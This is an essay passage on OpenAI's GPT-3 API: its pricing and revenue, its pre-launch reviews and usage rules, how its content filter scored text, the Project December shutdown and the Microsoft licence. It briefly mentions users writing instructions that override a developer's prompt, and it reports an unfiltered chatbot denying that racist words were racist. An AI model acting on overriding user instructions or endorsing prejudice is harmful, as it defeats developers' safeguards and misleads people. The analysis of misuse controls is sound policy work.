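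| Plan | Monthly price | Tokens included | Price per 1,000 included tokens | Price per 1,000 extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | Free | 100,000, or three months' use if that ended sooner | Free | None listed |
| Create | $100 | 2 million | 5 cents | 8 cents |
| Build | $400 | 10 million | 4 cents | 6 cents |
| Scale | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement |

Extra tokens cost more than the included ones, so customers had reason to move up a plan as their usage grew. Someone on Create who used 5.75 million tokens in a month would pay $100 for the plan and $300 for the extra 3.75 million tokens, a total of $400, which was also the base price of Build.

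Synced's *Is OpenAI’s GPT-3 API Beta Pricing Too Rich for Researchers?* (2020) pointed out that the plans counted prompt tokens too. This made few-shot prompting expensive, because customers had to send their examples again with every request. A request that filled GPT-3's 2,048-token limit cost about 10 cents on the Create plan, and the free plan covered only 48 such requests.

OpenAI estimated that 2 million tokens were about 3,000 pages, so 100 pages cost roughly $3.30 on the Create plan. The GPT-3 paper had put the electricity for 100 pages at a few cents, so power accounted for around 1% of the price. The rest had to cover graphics cards, staff and idle time. Anything left over would go towards research, but OpenAI did not say how much, if any, that was.

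Murat Ayfer ran PhilosopherAI, a free website that generated philosophical arguments with GPT-3. According to Synced, he counted about 400 million tokens in two or three weeks and expected a bill of at least $4,000 a month. But that many tokens would have cost $16,000 at 4 cents per 1,000, or $23,800 on the Build plan, which charged more for extra tokens. Within days he gave Tech Monitor a new estimate of close to $18,000. He concluded that developers would have to pass the cost on to their users, and wondered how many people would pay five or ten cents for a summary of an article.

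His case also shows roughly where the size argument stopped applying. Assuming a graphics card rented for $3 an hour, which is realistic for 2020, sixteen cards would have cost about $35,000 a month. A business that needed 2 million tokens would have paid OpenAI far less, only $100. But $35,000 would have bought about 580 million tokens at OpenAI's 6-cent rate, and PhilosopherAI was already using about that many a month. If the rented cards could have handled its traffic, running GPT-3 independently would have cost this hobby project no more than the API.

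Reactions to the price were mixed. One person who was waiting to try the API called it "downright reasonable", while The Next Web thought GPT-3 would be too expensive for most hobbyists. Mark Riedl, who teaches at the Georgia Institute of Technology, said that the price would push start-ups to find income or capital early and that the scale "seems tipped toward established players". OpenAI had hoped for the opposite. Jay Alammar, a machine learning instructor and investor, thought that OpenAI's lead let it charge what it liked for now, and that cheaper competitors would eventually appear.

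Prices later fell sharply. An archived copy of OpenAI's *Pricing* page from January 2023 lists Davinci, the most powerful GPT-3 model, at 2 cents per 1,000 tokens. In a later price list, OpenAI priced a newer model, gpt-3.5-turbo, at a fifth of a cent per 1,000 tokens, and described its performance as on a par with the version of Davinci trained to follow instructions. That was between a twentieth and a fortieth of the 2020 prices. At that price, Ayfer's 400 million tokens would have cost $800. Customers who wanted their own fine-tuned version of Davinci paid much more, 12 cents per 1,000 tokens.

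Lower token prices made OpenAI's hope of reaching small businesses much more realistic than it had been in October 2020. This does not show that closed weights were necessary, because companies competing to host a published model would also have had every reason to cut prices.

### What the API earned

OpenAI did not charge for the API until October 2020, so it cannot have earned much from it that year. The financial figures that journalists later obtained do not cover 2020. Woo and Efrati, in *OpenAI’s Losses Doubled to $540 Million as It Developed ChatGPT*, cited three people with knowledge of the company's finances and reported that it lost around $540 million in 2022. This was roughly double the previous year's loss, which implies a loss of about $270 million in 2021. Revenue in 2022 was $28 million, according to Bend Bulletin's *Despite drama, ChatGPT maker OpenAI is growing revenue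 at a rapid pace* (2024). These figures come from press reports, not from accounts that OpenAI published.

If both figures for 2022 are right, OpenAI spent about $568 million and its revenue covered 5% of that. Most of the revenue probably came from the API and other business deals, because OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022 and did not sell subscriptions to it until 2023. So for more than two years after the API launched, investors paid for most of OpenAI's research and customers paid for very little of it.

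The revenue argument can still hold in a different form. Investors in a capped-profit company get a return only if it eventually sells something, and a paid API showed them that customers existed. On this view, the income from GPT-3 mattered less than the prospect of income from its successors. That is a plausible reason for a company to keep its weights closed, but it is more ambitious than the one OpenAI gave in 2020, which was to help pay for ongoing work.

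OpenAI's large revenues came later, and at first mostly from ChatGPT. At the end of 2023, its monthly revenue was equivalent to $1.6 billion a year. According to documents that the New York Times saw and Fortune (2024) summarised, the company expected $3.7 billion in 2024, with $2.7 billion from ChatGPT and $1 billion from everything else, so the API accounted for at most 27% of expected revenue. Palazzolo, in *A Peek Behind OpenAI’s Financials; Don’t Underestimate China*, also reported that ChatGPT subscriptions brought in the majority "by quite a margin".

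In 2020 OpenAI was right that it could sell access to language models, but it did not foresee that its best customers would be members of the public paying for a chatbot. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, recalled that the company had launched ChatGPT as a "research preview" and that people had taken it up "on a scale that no one predicted" (Friar 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*).

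The API has since become a much larger business. In January 2026 Altman said it had added more than $1 billion of annualised revenue in one month. The Decoder's *OpenAI's API business grew by $1 billion ARR last month* compared this with a company total of over $20 billion, and noted that Altman gave the API's growth but not its share of the total.

The most recent results are for the third quarter of 2026, when OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment on that figure. But Friar said in an interview that business sales had doubled since the previous quarter, consumer sales had grown by 20%, and each now brought in about half of revenue, as 孙 (2026) reported in Chinese in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*.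 These numbers are consistent, because for the total to rise from $6.7 billion to $10 billion at those two rates, business sales must have gone from about $2.5 billion to $4.9 billion, which is about half of the new total.

API sales make up at most about half of OpenAI's revenue, if they all count as business sales. The true share is lower because businesses also buy subscriptions and coding tools. 孙 reported that newer models had increased API sales but gave no separate figure for those sales.

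OpenAI's accounting may also make the API look smaller than it is. When a customer buys an AI service through a cloud company, OpenAI sometimes records only its own share of the payment, whereas its rival Anthropic records the full amount and counts the cloud company's cut as an expense. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, attributed two competing figures for OpenAI's annualised revenue, $50 billion and $70 billion, to this difference in accounting.

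OpenAI still spends much more than it earns, although its revenue has grown faster than its spending since 2022. Audited accounts for 2025, which the blogger Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, show costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion (Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*). The net loss was $38.5 billion, over $17 billion of which must have come from items outside those costs. In the third quarter of 2026, the adjusted operating loss, which leaves out some expenses, was $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. By that measure, OpenAI was spending about $2.09 for every dollar it took in, six years after it began selling access to GPT-3 to help pay for its research.

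## 2020 to 2021: how access was granted, reviewed and withdrawn

OpenAI's argument that the API would limit misuse depended on how well the company could choose its customers, check what they built and cut off anyone who caused harm. By late September 2020, it had received tens of thousands of applications for the API (OpenAI, 2020).

### From the waiting list to a prototype

Developers who wanted access to GPT-3 applied and joined a waiting list, which OpenAI kept until November 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021). OpenAI gave those it accepted a login and an API key, a string of characters that their software sent with every request. The key identified the account to bill, and OpenAI could disable it without affecting other customers.

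Developers with access could write prompts and build a prototype without further permission, as long as few other people used it. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user called Cents asked whether a program that only formatted documents needed approval. An OpenAI employee replied that developers had to request a review once more than five people received the API's output, even if those people were colleagues or trial users. Another developer wanted GPT-3 to identify which musician a public comment was about. His software would then look up the name in its own database, so users would never see GPT-3's output. The employee said that this also counted as going live, which required a review.

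According to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), tens of thousands of developers were building on the API by March 2021, and more than 300 applications were using GPT-3. Many of those developers were probably still experimenting and had never asked for a review, so these figures don't show how often OpenAI refused approval.

### The production review

In its compulsory review before launch, OpenAI considered whether it currently supported that kind of use, how open-ended and how risky the application was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the users would be. It ended access for uses that caused, or were intended to cause, physical, emotional or psychological harm, including harassment, intentional deception, radicalisation, spam and astroturfing (faking public support for a cause or product). It also ended access for applications with too few safeguards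 against misuse by their own users, so a developer could lose access before anyone had misused the product.

Developers applied through an OpenAI form. In an undated version of it, they described their product in no more than five lines and stated who would use it, how much text a user could enter and how much GPT-3 could return. They listed their safeguards, which could include telling users that an AI had written the text. They also recorded a video of up to two minutes for each feature, with at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. The video was probably the most useful part, since it showed what the product did when somebody tried to abuse it. OpenAI usually replied within two business days with an approval, a refusal or a request for more information.

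OpenAI's pre-launch review was quick and light. An OpenAI employee told jkane, in *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, that a high-level summary of the system was enough. OpenAI therefore relied heavily on developers to describe their products honestly and not to change them much afterwards.

The same employee said that the review was mainly about safety, not about whether an idea was original or compelling. She wrote that OpenAI wanted to help people get approved and tried to give feedback with rejections so that applicants could change their products. jkane had asked whether OpenAI or any successful applicant would publish an approved request as an example, which others in the discussion also wanted. One developer accepted that there had to be grey areas, but could not tell whether an application that fell in one was likely to pass or almost certain to fail.

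### Why OpenAI worried about open-ended text

OpenAI considered an application open-ended if people could easily use it to produce large amounts of text from any prompt. The simplest example is a website with an empty text box connected to GPT-3. OpenAI would have vetted the site's owner, but the owner would in effect be passing the model on to every visitor. Reviewers also could not judge such a site by its purpose, because visitors could use it to write a birthday poem or a thousand fake product reviews. With a narrow application, reviewers could at least list most of the things that might go wrong.

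This concern also matched the misuse OpenAI expected. OpenAI later wrote that its guidelines had at first focused on risks that research had led it to anticipate, such as misleading political content. That kind of abuse requires a lot of text on a subject the abuser chooses.

OpenAI listed several constraints that could make an application safer. One was to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that somebody reads the text before it is published or acted on. This catches mistakes and limits volume, because a person can read only so much in an hour. It offers no protection if the person reading is the spammer, so it works best together with restrictions on who may use the application, such as giving accounts only to the staff of a particular school. Those restrictions also make it harder for somebody who has lost an account to return under a new name.

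Limits on output and input length both made misuse harder. The fake news articles in the GPT-3 paper, which readers could barely tell from real ones, were about 200 words long, or roughly 270 tokens. An output limit of 60 tokens would leave enough room for a product slogan but not for such an article, unless the user pieced one together from several requests. Limiting the input was at least as important, because people programmed GPT-3 by writing instructions and examples. A short input field left users less room to write instructions that might override the developer's prompt and give GPT-3 a different job.

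Limits on topic had a similar purpose. The developer of a recipe assistant, for example, might have it reject any question that was not about cooking, so that people could not easily use it for medical advice. Developers could also edit the output before showing it, perhaps by deleting web addresses, or run it through a filter for offensive language. Finally, they could monitor the application while people used it. Monitoring catches patterns that are not visible in any single request, such as one account asking for hundreds of similar hotel reviews, but by then some of the reviews may already be online.

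### What the guidelines allowed

OpenAI published guidelines on which uses it would approve, but they did not bind its reviewers. Tingiris (2021), in the Packt programming guide *Exploring GPT-3*, warned that OpenAI judged every application case by case and that the only way to be certain whether a use would be approved was to go through the review. OpenAI defined safety broadly, covering physical, psychological and social harm, including distress and misinformation as well as injury.

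The safest category was "Almost-always approvable". The example application in Packt's *Exploring GPT-3* seemed to fall into this category because it answered questions only from a file of answers the developer had supplied.

OpenAI was more hesitant about programs that summarised text. According to a rule that a developer quoted in the forum discussion *Confused with the use case guideline*, OpenAI "sometimes" approved summarisers that took at most a paragraph, or 150 tokens (about 110 words), and used OpenAI's content filter to exclude unsafe text. Most texts people want summarised are much longer. The developer asked whether the limit applied to everything a user entered or to each request sent to GPT-3, and concluded that OpenAI might approve a 600-token text split into four requests. If so, the rule still stopped users from sending GPT-3 long prompts, but a developer could get round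 it with a few lines of code.

Chatbots caused the most confusion. In guidelines quoted in *Safety guidance*, another forum discussion, OpenAI said it occasionally approved chatbots for social conversation if they had extremely strong controls on topics and responses. It did not allow romantic or sexual chatbots, and a general friendship bot had to meet a "very high bar". In the same discussion, an OpenAI employee called open-ended chatbots "a disallowed use case". After a developer pointed out that the documentation did not say this, the employee explained that "open-ended" meant able to discuss any topic. An answer in *Is it allowed if I use the API* was no, on the grounds that people might become attached to the chatbot, misuse it, or ask it for medical or legal advice.

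Developers also understood that they could not use GPT-3 to write social media posts ready to copy and paste. In *Can you use GPT-3 to help users write social content?*, one developer asked whether a tool that only suggested changes to a user's own draft would be acceptable. Another thought it would, because the user had to supply the raw material.

OpenAI also changed its rules while people were building on the API. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies*, it updated its guidelines in August 2021 and again in November, when it revised the lists of approved and disallowed uses and added a section on content.

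### How the content filter worked

OpenAI's content filter classified text as safe (0), sensitive (1) or unsafe (2). An OpenAI employee told Giada, in *How does the content filter work?*, that the company had built it to err on the side of caution. A message for users in *Content-Filter JS code* described unsafe text as text that was profane, prejudiced or hateful, was not safe for work, or portrayed certain groups or people in a harmful way.

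The filter was itself a language model. Sample code posted by robgon-art (2021), *Get warning level of text from GPT-3*, shows how a program used it. The program sent the text to the filter with the word "Label:" at the end, and the filter continued with one of the three numbers. If the number was 2, the program checked the probability the filter had assigned to that label. The API reported this as a natural logarithm, and the cut-off was −0.355, which corresponds to a probability of about 70%. Below the cut-off, the program discarded the 2 and used whichever of 0 and 1 was more probable. For example, if the filter gave a text a 65% chance of being unsafe, 25% of being sensitive and 10% of being safe, the program would label it sensitive.

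The filter still raised false alarms. In *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names*, a developer described how it had labelled a harmless comparison of English and Japanese animal names unsafe. The label had a log probability of −0.35437, or a probability of 70.16%, just above the cut-off of 70.12%. Someone who replied had the rule backwards and told the developer that the text had passed. In *Other languages and unsafe completions*, Cosmin reported that the filter had flagged an innocent text in Romanian. OpenAI generally advised developers not to show flagged text to users, so these mistakes could make a product worse, particularly in languages other than English.

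In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a team of developers described testing a general-knowledge chatbot without turning on the filter. The chatbot gave good travel advice about Hawaii, but when the team asked whether certain racist words were racist, it said the words were not. The team concluded that OpenAI had reason to be careful about chatbots.

The filter was designed to catch offensive language, but most of the uses OpenAI explicitly banned don't require any. A fake hotel review, a phishing email or a wrong answer about a medicine can be polite. OpenAI had to rely on the review and monitoring to catch deception, spam and astroturfing.

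### Two applications under review

The two invented applications below illustrate how OpenAI's five questions separated one product from another. One is a tool that helps teachers write quiz hints for their pupils, and the other is a free-form text generator that writes whatever its users ask for.

| OpenAI's question | Quiz-hint tool | Free-form text generator |
|---|---|---|
| "Is this a currently supported use case?" | Probably, since it does one narrow job | Doubtful, since it has no particular job |
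| "How open-ended is the application?" | Barely. A teacher selects a quiz question and gets a hint of up to 40 tokens, or about 30 words | Completely. Users enter any instruction and get up to 750 words |
| "How risky is the application?" | A hint may be wrong or give away the answer | Users may produce fake reviews, phishing emails or dangerous advice |
| "How do you plan to address potential misuse?" | The teacher approves each hint, and pupils cannot send text to GPT-3 | The site has a content filter and forbids spam in its terms of use |
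| "Who are the end users of your application?" | Teachers with school accounts | Anyone with an email address |

A teacher who approves 20 hints reads at most 600 words, so a person checks everything GPT-3 writes. If the text generator has 1,000 users who each request ten full-length texts a day, it produces 7.5 million words daily, and people can check only a tiny sample.

OpenAI would probably have approved the quiz tool and refused the text generator. The generator's developer could have reapplied with shorter outputs, verified accounts and a single subject, such as descriptions of furniture. Each change would have made abuse harder but also removed something that honest users wanted. For example, a novelist who wanted help with a chapter could not have used a tool limited to short descriptions of furniture.

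### After approval

Each approved application had a token quota, which capped its usage and limited the damage if somebody abused the application or stole its key. Developers paid only for the tokens they used. Those who wanted to exceed the default limits on input or output had to explain why in the review form. OpenAI also expected developers to submit another request when they added features.

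AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) reported that OpenAI monitored live applications for misuse. By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day. Reading all of them would have taken 37,500 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, so OpenAI could only use software to search for suspicious text or have people read samples. In April 2021 a new monitoring system revealed that some players of the text adventure AI Dungeon were getting it to write sexual stories involving children, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The game's developer, Latitude, admits in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that the filter it rushed out to avoid losing access led to wrongful bans.

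OpenAI could revoke a developer's access for refusing a condition as easily as for sending spam. The application then stopped working unless its developer had another model ready.

### Access for researchers

OpenAI ran a separate academic access programme for outside researchers, partly to study how people might misuse the models. In September 2020 it was working with what it called "a very limited number" of researchers and already had results from partners at the Middlebury Institute, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Tens of thousands of people had applied, and OpenAI gave priority to research on fairness and representation, which includes how a model portrays different groups of people.

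That was a sensible priority, because the GPT-3 paper had found clear signs of bias and OpenAI had few ways to correct it. But it meant that the company selling GPT-3 decided which questions outsiders could investigate first. A researcher who wanted to study how well the model reasoned, or how much of its training text it had memorised, had to wait longer or get access as an ordinary customer. OpenAI still subsidises research. Researchers can now apply to it for up to $1,000 of API credits, which last 12 months and work with any of its publicly available models.

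### Project December

The best-known case of lost access in this period involved Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer in California. *The Jessica Simulation* (Fagone, 2021), an article in the San Francisco Chronicle, described how Rohrer built a chatbot service called Project December in the summer of 2020. He started with GPT-2, which he could run on rented servers without anyone's permission. Then a Twitter follower sent him a login for the GPT-3 beta, which he was not supposed to have.

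Users paid $5 for an account and could talk to ready-made characters, such as a friendly companion called Samantha, or create their own by writing a short introduction and one example of how the character spoke. In September 2020 Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian writer, used the service to imitate his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, who had died of liver disease eight years earlier. He gave it some of her old messages, and the first conversation lasted ten hours. Barbeau felt calmer in the following months and partly credited the chatbot. Pereira's mother was glad if it comforted him but did not want to talk to it herself. One of Pereira's sisters doubted that it was a healthy way to grieve and asked what would happen to people if the AI became unavailable.

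The Chronicle published the story in July 2021. According to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021), Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity, and within days of the Chronicle story the company raised concerns about his service. It worried that users could train chatbots to be racist or overtly sexual. OpenAI told Rohrer he could either close the service or accept restrictions, including an automated monitoring tool. He refused the restrictions, and on 1 September he posted OpenAI's email ending his access, calling it Samantha's "death sentence".

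Rohrer had explained his refusal in an interview with CodeNewbie shortly before the cut-off, saying that OpenAI wanted him to record all conversations and flag some of them. He considered this a gross violation of his users' privacy and thought adults could decide for themselves what to type into their own computers. He said the examples OpenAI gave him of what it feared included the chatbot encouraging a depressed person to commit suicide and a voter asking it whom to vote for. He took the first more seriously. He also complained that OpenAI's rules blocked most of the more innovative uses of GPT-3, and admitted that his own service had existed only because OpenAI had not noticed it.

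OpenAI did not comment to the reporters covering the case, so its side comes from its rules and from Rohrer's account. The rules clearly supported its decision. Project December let users write their own characters, including companions, and talk to them about anything. Rohrer conceded that some users had probably made theirs sexually explicit. He had launched with a borrowed login, and he would not monitor conversations. The Next Web (2021) also sided with OpenAI, but because its columnist thought the chatbot was a "silly little snake oil project" that exaggerated what GPT-3 could do.

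It is much less clear whether the service was harmful. Barbeau's experience seems to have been good for him, but he was one user, and a chatbot with no safeguards could have said something terrible to another grieving person. Rohrer normally had no access to his users' conversations, so he could not have known if it had. That protected their privacy, but it also means the absence of known victims is weak evidence that the service was safe.

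The case fits less well with OpenAI's claim that an API made misuse easier to control. Project December sold the public access to GPT-3 for about a year. The production review was mandatory for most of that time, but OpenAI acted only after a major newspaper had written about the service. It was then able to end the service's use of GPT-3 within weeks, which would have been impossible if Rohrer had had the weights. OpenAI was, however, poor at noticing who was using the model, at least when a small service did not want attention.

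### Should one company have decided?

Like Rohrer, the developer who started the discussion *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* objected to OpenAI's control over what people could build. A change in the guidelines had made the application he was developing unacceptable. He called the changes arbitrary and said they made it risky to build anything on GPT-3. He argued that context mattered, because nobody would mistake a game character for a source of medical advice. He suspected that OpenAI banned flirtatious chatbots to avoid bad publicity, not because they were dangerous.

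A reply listed the risks, quoting OpenAI's documentation. A chatbot might give someone false information in a medical emergency, encourage self-harm or violence, or spread prejudice. If it controlled physical equipment, it could injure somebody. OpenAI also answered that the rules were temporary. It said in September 2020 that it would keep refining its categories to support more uses, and repeated in November 2021 that it expected to allow more over time.

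The list of risks is a good answer to the claim that chatbots are harmless. Rohrer called that danger "laughable", but it was reasonable to worry about a persuasive program talking privately to someone who was suicidal. The list is a weaker answer to the point about games, and it hardly explains why a program that summarises text should accept only 110 words at a time. OpenAI's broader rules make more sense as the precautions of a company that didn't yet know which uses were dangerous and had few people to find out. Refusing a whole category took less work than examining every product in it, but it also meant refusing honest developers.

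Some rules were unavoidable for a hosted model, and OpenAI's competitors had them too. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that also sold access to language models, banned fraud, harassment, spam and misinformation in its *Responsible use* document and reserved the right to suspend customers. But it let developers launch without additional approval if they followed its requirements, including that a person be involved before AI-written text was posted. OpenAI could have done the same while keeping GPT-3's weights private. The need to respond to misuse justified rules and a way to enforce them, but that need alone did not require OpenAI to approve every product in advance.

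The complaint is most convincing about how OpenAI made its decisions. The company wrote the rules, interpreted them and could change them while a product was in development. One of its employees contradicted its documentation on whether open-ended chatbots were forbidden, and developers had no published decisions to learn from. Developers who thought a refusal was mistaken could email OpenAI, but they would be appealing to the company that had made the decision. Publishing a few anonymised approvals and refusals, as developers on the forum had suggested, would have fixed part of this with little effort.

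The effect of OpenAI's decisions about access depended on what other models developers could use. In mid-2020 no other company sold access to a comparable model, so a refusal from OpenAI effectively ended many projects. A year later Rohrer had already connected Project December to GPT-J, a much smaller model that he could run without anyone's approval because EleutherAI had published its weights.

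## September 2020: the exclusive licence to Microsoft

On 22 September 2020, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a licensing agreement in separate blog posts. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that Microsoft was teaming up with OpenAI "to exclusively license GPT-3". OpenAI wrote that it had "agreed to license" the model to Microsoft "for their own products and services", and did not use the word "exclusive".

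The two companies agreed that OpenAI would keep offering GPT-3 and its future models through the API, and that customers could continue building with it. InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* (2020) pointed out that Microsoft had licensed the model "exclusively" although OpenAI would still sell access to it. VentureBeat reported that the deal's implications were not immediately clear.

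Neither post gave the licence's price or duration. The companies also did not explain what Microsoft would physically receive, or whether OpenAI was still free to publish the weights.

### What was exclusive

Unlike API customers, Microsoft got the right to use the model itself, so it could run GPT-3 under its own control and build it into the software it sold.

GPT-3's weights were probably already on Microsoft's hardware. OpenAI had trained the model on a supercomputer in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and ran the API on Azure too. VentureBeat described the supercomputer as having more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 graphics cards. A cloud company normally cannot put its customers' files into its own products, but the licence gave Microsoft permission to do so with GPT-3.

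Lawyers often call a licence "exclusive" if it shuts out even the owner, and "sole" if the owner may keep using the technology but nobody else can get a licence. By that usage, Microsoft's was closer to a sole licence. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in court in May 2026 that OpenAI kept the right to commercialise its own technology despite Microsoft's exclusive licence.

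The licence's exclusivity mainly affected other large companies, such as Google and Amazon, which could not have bought the same rights to GPT-3. Their staff could still apply to use the API like anyone else, and the licence changed nothing for small developers.

The deal made it less likely that OpenAI would eventually publish GPT-3, as it had published GPT-2. Publishing the weights under an open licence would give everyone the rights that an exclusive licensee has paid for, so OpenAI could hardly do so while Microsoft's licence remained exclusive.

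### What the court documents added

More details came out through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers summarised the companies' 2019 agreement in an order (*Musk v. Altman*, FindLaw). The agreement gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to commercialise one of OpenAI's models for one year, during which the model could not be open source.

The judge did not name the model, but it was most likely GPT-3. OpenAI had presented the GPT-3 licence as part of the partnership it announced in 2019, and GeekWire reported that one of Microsoft's lawyers asked Nadella at the trial about a 2020 exclusive licence to GPT-3. If GPT-3 was the model and the year began with the licence's announcement, the original period of exclusivity would have ended in September 2021. But the companies widened Microsoft's rights in March 2021, so the actual end date is uncertain.

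The ban on open-sourcing may have been a fourth reason for OpenAI to keep the weights private, besides the three it gave in June 2020. In July 2019, 11 months before it launched the API, OpenAI had promised Microsoft a year's exclusive use of a model. If it already expected that model to be GPT-3, it was not entirely free to publish the weights, whatever it thought about misuse. However, the agreement was not a general ban on releasing models, since OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November 2019.

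The judge mentioned no separate fee for the licence. The licence was probably part of a larger exchange, in which Microsoft invested $1 billion, built a supercomputer and became OpenAI's exclusive supplier of cloud computing. The 36-page contract became public as a trial exhibit in 2026, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*.

Other exhibits help explain why Microsoft wanted such rights. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the case, reported that Scott had become "very, very worried" in 2019 about how far Microsoft was behind Google in training models. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, would have preferred the company to develop its own AI. Amy Hood, its finance chief, expected Azure to earn Microsoft far more than its capped return on the investment. Nadella later testified that Microsoft was "outsourcing essentially a lot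 of the core IP development" (intellectual property), and that he had wanted to make sure Microsoft could use the results, an assurance that an API customer would not have had.

These documents are a partial record, since Musk's lawyers chose many of them to support his case. But they match the companies' public statements on the main point, that Microsoft was paying for a right to OpenAI's technology as well as a share of its profits.

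### A second company in control of the model

OpenAI's safety argument for the API depended on OpenAI reviewing and monitoring what customers built. The licence let Microsoft build products without being an API customer, and neither company said in September 2020 that OpenAI would review those products. Microsoft would decide which uses were acceptable, how to filter the output and which users to cut off.

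The licence weakened OpenAI's safety argument in its original form, because GPT-3 was no longer subject to a single set of rules. It also made the limits of the policy less clear. If one company could have the model because it was responsible, OpenAI could have offered the same terms to another responsible company or a university. But OpenAI had published no standard for licensees, and exclusivity ruled out others however careful they were.

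Licensing GPT-3 to one company was very different from letting anyone download it. Microsoft had a reputation to protect, a contract with OpenAI and enough money to pay damages if sued. Its customers would normally use GPT-3 through software on its servers, so Microsoft could change a filter or close an account, as OpenAI could. An anonymous spammer with a downloaded copy would face none of these constraints.

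Suppose OpenAI and Microsoft each wrongly approve 5% of harmful applications, independently of each other. Someone with a harmful project has a 5% chance of approval if they apply only to OpenAI, and a 9.75% chance (1 − 0.95²) if they apply to both. With a public download, everyone who can find suitable hardware succeeds. In this example, a second gatekeeper nearly doubles the risk, but the risk is still about a tenth of what it would be with public weights.

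The real figures are unknown. The example also assumes that Microsoft checks its customers about as carefully as OpenAI does. The products Microsoft sold from 2021 provide some evidence about whether it does.

### From formulas to code

Microsoft announced its first product feature based on GPT-3 in May 2021. It was for Power Apps, a tool office workers use to build simple business software. Power Apps has its own formula language, Power Fx, which resembles spreadsheet formulas. The new feature let users describe what they wanted in ordinary English, such as a list of products whose names start with "kids", and GPT-3 would then suggest a formula.

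OpenAI's reviewers would have had little reason to object to the feature, because it did one narrow job, its output was short, and a person chose whether to use it. A wrong formula might produce a bad sales report, but a spammer could do little with Power Fx. The first commercial use of the licence was therefore less risky than many of the applications OpenAI's own customers were proposing.

GitHub Copilot had a much wider range. GitHub, which Microsoft has owned since 2018, is a website where programmers store and share code. It released a preview of Copilot in June 2021 and began selling it to individual programmers a year later for $10 a month. Copilot reads the code around the user's cursor and suggests how to continue it, from the rest of a line to a whole function, much as GPT-3 continues English text. Programmers can accept, edit or ignore the suggestion.

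Copilot ran on Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on public code from GitHub. The largest version in the Codex research paper had 12 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3. The September 2020 announcements covered only GPT-3, so Microsoft's right to use Codex may have come from the wider rights it negotiated in March 2021, three months before Copilot's preview.

The way OpenAI built Codex led to a different complaint about openness. Anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in November 2022, alleging that Copilot reproduced open source code without the credit its licences required. They objected that the companies had used code shared on certain conditions to make a product whose weights nobody outside could download. In a later version of their complaint, HackerNoon's *DOE vs. Github (amended complaint)* (2023), they described OpenAI as "intertwined" with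 Microsoft and GitHub. They said that Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, was a director of both Microsoft and OpenAI, though he had left OpenAI's board a few months earlier.

Microsoft's close relationship with OpenAI makes it less plausible that Microsoft was operating entirely without OpenAI's knowledge, although their shared director is not evidence of who checked Copilot for safety. According to Piedmont Exedra, Microsoft also obtained the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and it will eventually be entitled to place one for every ten OpenAI employees. The placements were meant to bring know-how back to Microsoft, not to let OpenAI supervise Microsoft's products.

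### The Azure OpenAI Service

In November 2021 Microsoft announced its own service for businesses that wanted to build with GPT-3, the Azure OpenAI Service. Customers sent text to the model and paid for what they used, as OpenAI's customers did. They also got Azure's security controls, private network connections and support contracts, which mattered to banks and other large companies.

OpenAI had announced a licence for Microsoft's "own products and services", which only loosely describes the Azure service, since other firms use it to build their own products. But VentureBeat had reported in 2020 that, under the 2019 deal, Microsoft would package some of OpenAI's intellectual property and sell it to partners, and the Azure service was much closer to that plan than a formula helper was.

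Microsoft governed access to it much as OpenAI had governed the API in 2020:

| Question | OpenAI's API in late 2020 | Azure OpenAI Service at its launch in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could join? | Applicants from a waiting list | Invited businesses |
| Did customers have to describe their use? | Yes, before going live | Yes, when they applied for access |
| Were there filters? | Yes, developers could run OpenAI's filter on the output | Yes, Microsoft supplied content filters |
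| Who enforced the rules? | OpenAI | Microsoft |

OpenAI dropped its waiting list in the same month that Microsoft announced its invitation-only service, so for a time GPT-3 was harder to get from Microsoft than from OpenAI. When Microsoft opened the service more widely in January 2023, it still required customers to apply and explain what they planned to build. This is good evidence that licensing a model to one accountable company is not much like releasing it to the public.

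The invitation-only Azure service fits less well with Scott's September 2020 announcement, in which he wrote that Microsoft wanted its AI platform to be available to "researchers, entrepreneurs, hobbyists, businesses". A hobbyist had little chance of an invitation in 2021.

Microsoft also monitored customers' use. It could store their prompts and the model's output for up to 30 days, and its employees could review text that its software had flagged. Some approved customers, such as those handling confidential records, could ask Microsoft to turn off this storage and human review. This was reasonable for a hospital, for example, but it gave up part of the oversight that OpenAI had presented as the advantage of an API. Jason Rohrer lost his access to GPT-3 after objecting to OpenAI's monitoring on privacy grounds, while a large Azure customer with a similar objection could apply for an exemption.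 The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because a business with a known identity and a narrow use is easier to trust than a public website where anyone can design a chatbot.

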